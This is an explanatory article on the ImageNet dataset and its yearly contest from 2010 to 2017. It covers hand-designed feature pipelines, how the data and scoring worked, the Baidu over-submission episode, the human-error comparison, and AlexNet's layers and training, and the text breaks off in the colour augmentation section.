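# How ImageNet and the ILSVRC networks (AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet) became the reference point for image classification

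## Image recognition before 2012

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs from the web, which its makers sorted under nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. From 2010 to 2017, a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), ranked computer programs by how well they recognized 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. Researchers came to compare later image classifiers with four convolutional neural networks from the contest: AlexNet (2012), VGG and GoogLeNet (both 2014), and ResNet (2015). Convolutional networks date from the late 1980s, but the leading entries in the contest's first two years used other methods.

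### Learning from labelled images

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) defines image classification as determining which object classes are present in an image, whereas detection also requires locating every object. A classification program takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs a score for each class. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Most of them change if a dog in the picture moves slightly to the left or a cloud covers the sun.

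Nobody knows how to write down a formula that leads from pixels to "dog". The programmer instead fixes the general form of the formula and leaves many adjustable numbers in it, the parameters or weights. A training procedure then sets these with the help of a training set, a collection of images with their correct labels. Since a program could do perfectly on those images just by storing them, researchers measure its error on a test set of other images. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give an approximate rule for the difference between the two errors:

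test error − training error ≈ k (h / P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h is the program's capacity (roughly, how wide a range of functions its parameters allow), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. The gap narrows with more examples and widens with more capacity. But more capacity also lets the program fit the training set better, so there is a best capacity for any amount of data. The ratio of capacity to examples helps explain much of the history of image recognition before 2012.

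Training consists of lowering a loss, a single number that is large when the answers are wrong. In the convolutional networks that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe, a last step (the softmax) turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With p at 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; with p at 0.01 it is 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if w grew slightly, and then moves w the other way:

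w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all these slopes in one pass from the output back to the input. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of images (Zeiler and Fergus used 128), which makes the slopes noisy but the training much faster.

### What a convolutional network computes

The simplest network for images would connect every pixel to every unit of the next layer. LeCun and colleagues object that this takes a great many weights, and that the network would have to learn the same stroke or edge separately for every place where it might appear. It would also make no use of the relationship between neighbouring pixels, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the result of training.

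A convolutional layer avoids both problems with small filters. A 3 by 3 filter, for example, has nine weights. To apply it to a grey image, the computer places the filter over the top left corner, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the nine products and one more learned number, the bias. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered the image. If the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, the result is large at vertical edges where the image goes from dark on the left to light on the right. The grid of results is called a feature map. In most modern networks, a function then replaces every negative value with zero.

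A layer has many filters, and each produces its own feature map, or channel. In the next layer every filter covers all the incoming channels at once, so it can respond to combinations, say of two edges that form a corner. This makes the count of weights simple. For a layer of 3 by 3 filters that takes in 64 channels and puts out 128, it is

3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728

and *VGGNet* (2014), which lists one of the ILSVRC networks layer by layer, has exactly such a layer, with 128 biases besides. The number of multiplications is the number of weights times the number of output positions, because every weight comes into use once at each position. The layer in question has 112 by 112 positions, so one image costs 73,728 × 12,544, or about 925 million multiplications. On a grid of half the height and width, the same weights would cost a quarter of that. If the layer instead connected every incoming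 value to every outgoing one, it would need about 1.3 trillion weights.

Pooling layers shrink the grid, typically by dividing each feature map into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeping only the average or the largest value of each block. This saves computation in later layers. According to LeCun and colleagues, it also makes the classifier less dependent on the exact positions of features. A handwritten seven has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a downward stroke at the bottom, but their exact positions vary from writer to writer, so a classifier that depended on them would do worse.

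One or more fully connected layers follow several rounds of convolution and pooling. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, and the last layer produces one score per class. Convolutions reuse a small set of weights across the image, but a fully connected layer has many weights and uses each only once per image. In networks of 2013, the first fully connected layer could take in 9,216 values and put out 4,096, which required 37.7 million weights. Such a network therefore has most of its weights near the end but does most of its computation near the beginning.

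### The pipeline of 2010 and 2011

The leading ILSVRC entries of 2010 and 2011 followed an approach that LeCun and colleagues had called traditional in 1998. A feature extractor, designed largely by hand, turns the image into a list of informative numbers, and a general-purpose classifier learns from them. By 2010 this approach had three stages.

The first step describes small patches of the image, usually with SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. SIFT samples the brightness gradient (the direction and strength of change from dark to light) at 16 by 16 points, divides the patch into 4 by 4 cells, and adds up the gradient strength in each of eight directions within each cell. The result is a vector of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. SIFT then scales the vector to length one to cancel changes in contrast, caps every entry at 0.2 so that a few strong edges cannot dominate, and scales it again.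 For classification, researchers computed SIFT descriptors on a dense grid. In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues computed one every three pixels at seven scales.

An image now has thousands of descriptors, and the second stage has to turn them into one vector of fixed length. The older way was the bag of visual words. A clustering algorithm sorts a large sample of descriptors into groups, and each image becomes a histogram of how many of its patches fall into each group. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, point out that this throws information away, since it records only which group a patch belongs to. Their Fisher vector also records how the patches differ from the typical member. It replaces the groups with a mixture of K Gaussian distributions, each with a weight w_k, a mean μ_k and a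 spread σ_k. For an image with T descriptors x_t, and with γ_t(k) for the degree to which descriptor t belongs to Gaussian k, it computes

mean part: 1/(T√w_k) · Σ_t γ_t(k) · (x_t − μ_k)/σ_k

spread part: 1/(T√(2w_k)) · Σ_t γ_t(k) · [(x_t − μ_k)²/σ_k² − 1]

and strings these together for all K Gaussians. A patch exactly at the mean of its Gaussian adds nothing to the first part, so the vector mostly reflects what is unusual about the image.

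The third stage is a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM). For each class, it assigns one weight to each entry of the vector and scores the image by the weighted sum of the entries.

*Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, 2010) describes the full procedure the Xerox team used in the first contest. The team shortened the descriptors to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), used 256 Gaussians and computed a separate Fisher vector for each of eight image regions to keep some information about layout. This produced 2 × 64 × 256 × 8 = 262,144 numbers per image, which took up about a megabyte, or 1.4 terabytes for all the contest's images. The team compressed the vectors to 20 gigabytes and decompressed them one at a time during training. With SIFT alone, the procedure took 93 hours on one machine with 16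 processors, 66 of them spent on the linear classifiers.

| Stage | What it produces | Where its numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 128 numbers per patch | Rules that people wrote |
| PCA | 64 numbers per patch | A fit to sample patches, without labels |
| Gaussian mixture | 256 typical kinds of patch | A fit to sample patches, without labels |
| Fisher vector and image regions | One vector per image | Rules that people wrote |
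| Linear SVM | One score per class | Training on labelled images |

With 1,000 classes, the Xerox classifiers had about 262 million learned weights for SIFT features alone, more than four times as many as the network that won in 2012. The team trained them by a form of gradient descent. But all these weights were in a single final layer, so errors on training images could not change the earlier steps. If SIFT discarded a detail that distinguishes two dog breeds, more labelled data could not recover it. In *Deep Fisher Kernels*, Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert later expressed the pipeline as alternating linear and non-linear steps, much like a neural network, and used the labels to train the Gaussian mixture as well.

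The approach was still improving. The contest counted an image as an error if its label was missing from a program's five best guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the Xerox team came second in 2010 with an error rate of 33.6% and won in 2011 with 25.8%. The 2010 winner, a group from NEC, reached 28.2% by combining SIFT with a second hand-designed descriptor. Gains like these came mostly from people finding better rules. For example, in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large Scale Image Classification*, Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010) modified the original Fisher vector and raised its score on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark, from 47.9% to 58.3%.

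### Small datasets

Researchers had developed these methods on collections far smaller than ImageNet. Caltech 101, from 2003, has about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories such as watches, ants and pianos. Most show one centered object with little clutter around it. In the usual test, researchers trained on 15 to 30 images per category, or at most about 3,000 in total.

PASCAL VOC was harder and, as a yearly contest with a public dataset, became the model for ILSVRC. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, lists its twenty classes as seven vehicles, six household objects, six animals and "person". The photographs came from Flickr and often contained objects from several classes. For each class, a program gave every image a confidence score for containing at least one example. The images were ranked by these scores, and the program's result, measured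 as average precision, was high if the images that did contain an example came near the top. The organizers kept the test labels private. The 2007 edition had about 10,000 images, and the 2010 edition had 19,737.

With so few examples, a large network is likely to overfit, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of the training images. A network with 60 million parameters, the size of the 2012 winner, would have had some 20,000 parameters for every training image in Caltech 101. It would also have had to learn from those images that contrast does not matter and that an edge is the same wherever it appears, although convolution builds in the second property. SIFT builds in both and needs no training images to do so. The linear classifiers trained on SIFT features had many weights too, but the SVM penalizes large weights, which keeps their effective capacity well below the raw count. Even in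 2014, when Chatfield and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained network on PASCAL VOC, they had to lower the learning rate in all but the last layer to prevent overfitting.

Small datasets also made it practical to use classifiers that were slow to train. The PASCAL winners of 2007 and 2008 used non-linear SVMs, whose training time, according to Sánchez and colleagues, grows somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of images. Training on a hundred times as many images would therefore take between ten thousand and a million times as long. This made such methods impractical on ImageNet, which is one reason the entries of 2010 and 2011 relied on linear classifiers.

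### LeNet

By 2012, convolutional networks had been in commercial use for over a decade. LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues presented in 1998, read handwritten characters from images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its first layer has six 5-by-5 filters, each with a bias, for a total of 156 parameters. The layer applies each filter at 28 by 28 positions, which makes 122,304 connections. The whole network has 345,308 connections but only about 60,000 parameters. Its training set, MNIST, contained 60,000 digits.

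LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of 10,000 test digits, and 0.8% after its makers added 540,000 artificially distorted copies of the training images to the training set. A linear classifier on the raw pixels misclassified 12%, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer about 4.5%. LeNet-5's error fell as the training set grew from 15,000 digits to 30,000 and then to the full 60,000, and LeCun and colleagues concluded that more data would reduce it further. NCR built the network into its check-reading systems, which American banks used to process millions of checks a month.

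This showed that a network could learn its own features from pixels and beat most alternatives, though not all of them by much. SVMs reached 1.1% error on the same digits, and one variant reached 0.8%, but they needed far more computation per digit. Digits are also an easy case because the images are small and grey, with ten classes and nothing in the background. Photographs require far more computation. The single layer in the worked example above takes 925 million multiplications, about 2,700 times as many as all of LeNet-5.

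Zeiler and Fergus attribute the return of convolutional networks to training sets with millions of labelled images, fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs), and better ways to prevent overfitting, which implies that these had been missing before. They made this judgement in hindsight and worked on such networks themselves. Because the three came together in 2012, it is also hard to separate how much each one mattered. The order of events suggests that the images alone were not enough, since ILSVRC offered 1,461,406 of them from 2010, and for two years the winners used them to train linear classifiers on hand-designed features.

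## How the ImageNet dataset and its yearly contest worked

The first contest's 1,261,406 training images came from a database that a group at Princeton University had presented the year before. The contest organizers added new test images, a scoring rule and a deadline. The meaning of an ImageNet score in later papers depends on how the database was built and how the contest was designed.

### From dictionary entries to photographs

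WordNet groups words into synonym sets, or synsets, around 80,000 of which are for nouns. A bank beside a river and a bank that lends money belong to different synsets, so ambiguous words were already separated by meaning. WordNet also records which things are kinds of other things, so a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammals. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to find 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of the noun synsets, or about 50 million in all. They had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets by 2009, and the collection had reached 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014.

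To find candidate images, the group sent each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the group ran more queries. It added the word for the parent category where the dictionary definition contained it ("whippet" also became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound"), and it translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the group had over 10,000 candidates per synset on average. Only about one in ten search results matched the synset, so people had to check every candidate.

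That work went to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Workers saw a set of candidate images with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Some workers were careless, and careful ones disagreed about the finer categories, so several had to vote on each image, with the number depending on the category. For each synset, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of images. Deng and colleagues used these votes to estimate how likely an image was to be correct given its yes and no votes. With two yes votes and no objections, the probability was 97% for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat", and a third yes raised the latter to 90%. For the remaining images, the system kept collecting votes until this probability passed a preset threshold, which might take five voters for "Burmese cat" and far fewer for "cat".

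A separate group of people then checked a random sample of synsets from the mammal and vehicle branches and found that 99.7% of the images were correct on average. Russakovsky and colleagues got the same figure for the contest when they checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. Both checks tested whether the named object was in the picture. An image could pass even if it also showed several other objects with their own categories, and later studies that used stricter criteria found many more problems with the labels.

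The group also wanted its pictures to vary more than those in Caltech 101, where the objects were centered. It told workers to accept images regardless of clutter, hidden parts or the number of objects. To measure the variety, it averaged all the images of a synset and saved the average as a compressed file. If the photographs differ a lot, the average is a grey blur and the file is small. For the four animals compared, including the panda and okapi, ImageNet's files were smaller than Caltech 101's.

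Critics still complained that the objects in the contest images were too large and too central. An object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average contest class, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. Russakovsky and colleagues reply that the 537 contest classes with the smallest objects also average 24.1%, and that PASCAL has only 20 classes. This answers the complaint about size for about half of the contest's classes.

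### The 1,000 classes

The contest needed classes that exclude one another, but ImageNet's categories overlap, since every husky is also a dog. The organizers therefore chose 1,000 categories, called synsets, so that none was an ancestor of another. In 2010 they drew them at random from those available and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they added a task that required programs to locate the object, and replaced 321 classes because a category such as "New Zealand beach" can't be sensibly marked with a box. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. This brought the number of breeds to 120, about one class in eight, whereas PASCAL VOC had a single "dog" class.

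The list has not changed since. The organizers wanted a fixed benchmark while the rest of ImageNet went on growing, and from 2012 they also kept the same test images so that results from different years could be compared directly. The 2012 data, ImageNet-1k, has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class. The validation set, which teams used to check their own progress, has 50,000 images, 50 per class, and the test set has 100,000, 100 per class. The training images came straight from ImageNet. For the other two sets, the organizers collected new photographs by the same procedure and split them at random, so the test images were similar to the training images.

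### Top-5 error

With over a million images and 1,000 classes, the organizers could not afford to label everything in every picture. Each image has one label. If a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple and its label is "strawberry", a program has no means of knowing which of the two it should name. This is why the organizers allowed five answers per image. For image i with label C_i and answers c_i1 to c_i5,

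error = (1/N) · Σ_i min_j d(c_ij, C_i)

where N is the number of test images and d is 0 if the answer equals the label and 1 if it does not. The minimum over j is 0 as soon as one answer is right, so the formula gives the share of images on which all five are wrong. Five random guesses would produce an error of 99.5%, which is what one entry of 2014 scored.

Top-5 error allows a program five guesses per image, so one that cannot tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier can name both and still be marked correct. The measure therefore doesn't penalize much of the confusion that the dog breeds were supposed to expose.

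In the first two years the organizers also computed the top-1 error, which counts only the best guess, and a hierarchical error. In the hierarchical error, the penalty for a wrong answer is the height in WordNet of the lowest category that includes both the answer and the correct label, so mistaking one dog breed for another has a smaller penalty than mistaking a dog for a container ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, and from 2012 the organizers used only top-5 error.

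The localization task, introduced in 2011, used the same five answers but required a box with each. An answer counted only if the class was right and the program's box overlapped a true one by more than half of the area the two covered together. In 2014 GoogLeNet won classification, but VGG won localization with an error of 25.3% against GoogLeNet's 26.4%. A third task, detection, followed in 2013, and programs had to find every object from 200 broader classes.

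### Hidden labels and the margin of error

Each year the organizers released the data about four months before the deadline, with labels for the training and validation images but not for the test images. Teams uploaded a text file with their answers, and a server compared it with the test labels. Russakovsky and colleagues considered releasing the test labels, but that would have given teams too much room to fit their programs to them. They also considered having teams submit software for the organizers to run on secret images. This would have kept the test images hidden, but it was impractical with up to 100,000 of them. The organizers published the 2010 test labels and kept all later ones private. After each contest the server stayed open for research, with a limit of two submissions a week.

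To test whether the difference between two entries could be due to chance, the organizers used the bootstrap. They drew 100,000 images at random from the test set, with some images coming up several times and others not at all, and calculated the entry's error on that sample. They repeated this at least 20,000 times and cut off the extremes at both ends. For 2014, the middle 99.9% of the results ran from 6.40% to 6.92% for GoogLeNet, which scored 6.66%, and from 7.05% to 7.60% for VGG, which scored 7.32%. These two ranges do not overlap. The ranges for third and fourth place, which scored 8.06% and 8.11%, overlap almost completely, so their order could easily have been reversed on another 100,000 photographs.

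The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/N), gives nearly the same ranges. With p = 0.0666 and N = 100,000, the standard error is 0.079 percentage points, and going 3.29 standard errors either side gives a range of 6.40% to 6.92%. Both methods account only for chance in which photographs ended up in the test set. They leave out variation between training runs of the same network, and they are valid only if nobody has tuned a program to these particular images.

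### The Baidu submissions

That assumption failed in 2015. In the January version of their paper, Russakovsky and colleagues still wrote that they had never had a problem with researchers abusing the server. In February, *Deep Image* (2015), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, reported a record top-5 error of 5.33% from networks trained on a purpose-built supercomputer. By May the team claimed 4.58%, ahead of a Google network with 4.82%.

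The ImageNet organizers posted notices about the server on May 19 and June 2, 2015. They had found that a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48 in that time. The organizers asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for twelve months.

A rough calculation suggests how much repeated submissions could improve a score. At an error rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good programs made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would beat its true error rate by about 0.19 points, which is most of the 0.24-point gap between Baidu and Google. Versions of one system mostly fail on the same images, so luck alone would have helped less. A team that used each score to choose its next change could have gained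 more. Nobody can tell from the final score how much of the lead was real, which is the practical reason for limiting submissions. An effect of this size would still be small compared with the drop in error from 6.7% to 3.6% between the 2014 and 2015 contests.

### Results from 2010 to 2017

The table lists each year's best classification entry among those that used only the contest's images, plus two entries from 2012 and 2013 that did better with outside data. An ensemble here means several trained networks whose predictions the team averaged.

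| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error | Outside data | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Two hand-designed descriptors, SVM | 28.2% | No | No |
| 2011 | Xerox | Fisher vectors, linear SVM | 25.8% | No | No |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks | 16.4% | No | Yes |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks | 15.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% | No | Yes |
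| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deeper convolutional networks | 6.7% | No | Yes |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Networks with residual connections | 3.6% | No | Yes |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Mix of GoogLeNet's successors and residual networks | 3.0% | No | Yes |
| 2017 | WMW | Residual networks that also reweight their channels | 2.3% | No | Yes |

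The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* gives 3.57% for the 2015 ensemble. The 2016 figure comes from the organizers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). ImageNet lists the 2017 winner at 2.251%.

Every winner from 2012 on was an ensemble, so the table shows the scores teams reached by combining several networks. A single network of the same design does worse. Reports can easily make the mistake of comparing one design's ensemble score with another's single-network score, because the ensemble scores are better known.

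The first three rows also use three different lists of classes. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the number of classes and images stayed about the same. This is reasonable for drops of several points, but less safe for small ones. The best 2012 entry without a neural network had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, which used the same family of methods. The new dog breeds may be part of the reason. From 2012 on, the test set is the same in every row.

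Until 2013 the official contest accepted only entries trained on the provided images, so the 15.3% and 11.2% are not official results. The rule became hard to apply once researchers began to learn image features from large unlabelled collections, since it was unclear whether such features counted as outside data. In 2014 the organizers opened a separate track for entries that used outside data. Its winner had an error of 11.4%, much higher than GoogLeNet's. In 2017 the best such entry had an error of 2.71%, compared with 2.74% for the same team without the extra images.

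An average over 1,000 classes also hides large differences between them. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each class from any entry between 2012 and 2014. By that measure, 121 classes reached 100% accuracy, including the red fox and the stingray, while the worst reached 59%. Velvet, hooks, water bottles and restaurants were among the hardest. In a comparison that evened out how much of the picture the objects filled, natural objects averaged 97.0% and man-made ones 92.8%.

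Participation grew after a convolutional network first won in 2012. Park and colleagues count 35 entries in 2010, 15 in 2011, 29 in 2012, 81 in 2013, 123 in 2014, 157 in 2015, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017. Teams could enter several times, and the number of tasks also rose, so the number of teams is a better measure of participation. There were 21 teams in the first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. By 2013, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks.

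### The comparison with people

An error of 6.7% is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do, so Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page for human annotators. It showed a test image beside a list of all 1,000 classes, each with 13 example pictures from the training set. The list was searchable and followed the WordNet hierarchy, which kept similar classes together. The annotator picked five classes for each image, as a program had to.

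Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know which classes existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first. One trained on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images with an error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other trained on 100 images and then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the correct class in the list. Labelling took about a minute per image, though a dog, bird or monkey could take several.

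The well-known human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a member of the organizing team. He was right and GoogLeNet was wrong on 72 of his 1,500 images, and the reverse was true on 46. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a lead as large as his about 2% of the time. His error rate is also uncertain because it was estimated from only 1,500 images, with a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. In early 2015, Google researchers reported an error rate of 4.82% and wrote that they had passed the estimated accuracy of human raters, but 4.82% is well within that interval. ResNet's 3.57%, reported at the end of the year, is clearly below it.

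Even then, other people might have done better than Karpathy. He later estimated that a person who avoided silly mistakes would have an error rate of about 3%. The two annotators also tended to fail on different images. Of the 204 images they both labelled, both annotators missed only 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%. This comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because they had ten guesses between them and only one had to be right.

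Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors. Fine distinctions between breeds or species accounted for 37% of Karpathy's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. In another 24% of his errors, Karpathy had not thought of the correct class. GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects (21%), photographs with color filters (13%), and drawings, statues or plush toys (6%). Karpathy made no errors on small objects or artistic depictions, and only one of the images he got wrong had a filter.

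"Better than human" in 2015 therefore meant only that an ensemble of networks matched the labels more often than one practised person did, on photographs like those in ImageNet, with 1,000 fixed classes and five guesses per picture. A large part of that person's disadvantage was memory, since he had to keep 1,000 class names in mind and learn dog breeds from 13 pictures each, while the networks had seen hundreds of examples of every breed. The result did not show that a network sees better in general. People recognize far more than 1,000 kinds of things, and they did better than the networks on unusual pictures. The test also did not cover what was happening in a scene or which of its objects mattered.

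### The end of the contest

The 2017 contest was the last because its organizers considered the task solved, and that year's results support them. ImageNet lists 38 classification entries that used the provided data, and 29 of them, from nine of the eleven teams, had an error below 5%. Five years earlier, the lowest error was 16.4%.

The remaining errors were also becoming less informative. Among GoogLeNet's mistakes on the 1,500 images used in the human comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues found 24 images that showed several objects with no hint as to which one the label meant, and five that had wrong labels. Together these make up 1.9% of the images, while the 2017 winner had an error rate of 2.25%. The two figures come from different networks, and a later network may guess the intended object more often, but they suggest that a good part of the remaining improvement would have come from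 predicting how the labellers chose labels.

First and second place in 2017 were 0.23 percentage points apart, or about 230 images in the test set. This gap was several times the standard error, so random noise was not yet a problem, and the contest could have gone on ranking teams for some years. The organizers planned a harder contest on recognizing objects in three dimensions, but it never took place.

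The benchmark remained in use after the contest ended. The data moved to Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and ImageNet kept the evaluation server open under the old limit of two submissions a week. Researchers who did not want to wait could test their models as often as they liked on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels had always been public.

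## AlexNet and the 2012 result

AlexNet won the third contest, in 2012, with a top-5 error of 16.4%, while the best entry with hand-designed features had 26.2%. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, made it with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. They entered under the team name SuperVision, and the name AlexNet came later. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes a network that follows the same general plan as LeNet but has about a thousand times as many parameters. The article is a reprint of their 2012 conference paper with new opening and closing remarks.

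### One image, layer by layer

AlexNet needs images of a fixed size, so the team rescaled every photograph to make its shorter side 256 pixels and cut out the central square. They then subtracted the average training image and did no other preprocessing. The network's input is a 224 by 224 pixel patch of that square.

The first layer moves 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels and covering all three colours, across the patch in steps of four pixels. This produces 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values, with negative values set to zero. After a normalization step, a pooling layer keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window and shrinks the maps to 27 by 27. The second layer applies 256 filters of 5 by 5, and the same normalization and pooling shrink the maps to 13 by 13. The third, fourth and fifth layers use 3 by 3 filters with no pooling in between. A last pooling step leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6,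 or 9,216 values, which go through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. A third fully connected layer produces the 1,000 class scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

The parameter counts below include biases. The multiplications are in millions and rounded.

| Layer | Filters or inputs | Output | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,944 | 105 |
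| Convolution 2 | 256 of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,456 | 224 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,120 | 150 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,936 | 112 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,624 | 75 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 inputs | 4,096 | 37,752,832 | 38 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 inputs | 4,096 | 16,781,312 | 17 |
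| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 inputs | 1,000 | 4,097,000 | 4 |
| Total | | | 60,965,224 | 724 |

AlexNet's three fully connected layers contain 96% of its parameters, with 62% in the first alone, but account for only 8% of the multiplications. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that each convolutional layer contains no more than 1% of the parameters, which is slightly too low for the third (1.5%) and the fourth (1.1%). Even so, when they removed any one of the middle layers, top-1 accuracy fell by about two points. They took this as evidence that depth matters. It is decent evidence, but removing a layer also removes between a tenth and a fifth of the computation, which may explain some of the drop.

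The published dimensions of AlexNet's first layer are inconsistent. A filter 11 pixels wide, moving four pixels at a time, has 54 positions across a 224-pixel input, not the stated 55. An input of 227 pixels would give 55, as would adding a narrow blank border around the 224-pixel patch. The layer's reported size also differs between versions. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) list 253,440 values in the slides for their workshop talk, which has the same title as the paper, whereas the 2017 reprint lists 290,400 (55 × 55 × 96).

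### Faster training and a larger network

Earlier networks usually passed each weighted sum through a curve such as tanh, which flattens out towards −1 and 1. Where the curve is flat, its slope is close to zero, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. The problem grows with depth because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of the sigmoid, a similar curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Five layers of sigmoids therefore shrink the gradient at least a thousandfold.

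AlexNet uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU) instead:

f(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times as fast as the same network with tanh. This experiment measured only training speed, not accuracy on new images. But training speed limited what the team could try. If the factor of six held for AlexNet, a training run of under a week would have taken about a month with tanh. A ReLU that receives negative input for every image has a slope of zero and stops learning, so the team set the biases in most layers to 1 at the start to give the units positive inputs early in training.

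The network the team wanted was also too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on each of their graphics processors, so they put half of the filters on each of two processors. To save time, the processors exchanged data only at certain layers. The filters of the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from the maps on their own processor, which is why their depth in the table is 48 or 192 and not 96 or 384. The split network's top-1 error was 1.7 percentage points lower, and its top-5 error 1.2 points lower, than those of a network on one processor with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. This comparison shows the benefit of a larger network, and splitting a network of the same size might have no benefit. In every run, the split also led the first-layer filters on one processor to respond mostly to edges and patterns regardless of colour, and those on the other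 to respond mostly to colour.

The normalization step reduces a value when neighbouring feature maps also have large values at the same position. If a_i is the value in map i, the layer outputs

b_i = a_i / (2 + 0.0001 · Σ_j a_j²)^0.75

where the sum runs over five adjacent maps, including map i itself. The order of the maps is arbitrary, so which maps are neighbours is an accident. Still, this step lowered top-1 error by 1.4 points and top-5 error by 1.2. According to Dive into Deep Learning, batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values within each training batch, later replaced it.

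The pooling windows also overlap, because each is three positions wide and they are spaced two positions apart. Most earlier networks used windows that did not overlap. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that overlapping reduced top-1 error by 0.4 percentage points and top-5 error by 0.3, the smallest of the improvements they report.

### Overfitting

AlexNet has about 48 parameters for every training image. A label that picks one class out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so the labels provide about a fifth of a bit per parameter. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the network overfitted badly without countermeasures.

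One countermeasure was to alter the training images in ways that leave the label correct. The program takes each 224-pixel patch from a random position in the 256-pixel square and flips it left to right half of the time. By the team's count, this turns each photograph into 2,048 training examples, though these are very similar to one another. The team gives no error rate for training without random crops, but writes that it would have had to use a much smaller network without them. For testing, the program averages its predictions for ten patches (the four corners, the centre, and their mirror images). Averaging reduced top-5 error on the 2010 test set from 18.3% to 17.0%.

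The program also changed the colours. The team ran a principal component analysis on the colour values of all training pixels, which yields three directions p₁, p₂, p₃ in which colours vary most, with variances λ₁, λ₂, λ₃. Each time an image came up in training, the program drew three random numbers α from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and added the same amount to every pixel:

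α₁λ₁p₁ + α₂λ₂p₂ + α₃λ₃p₃

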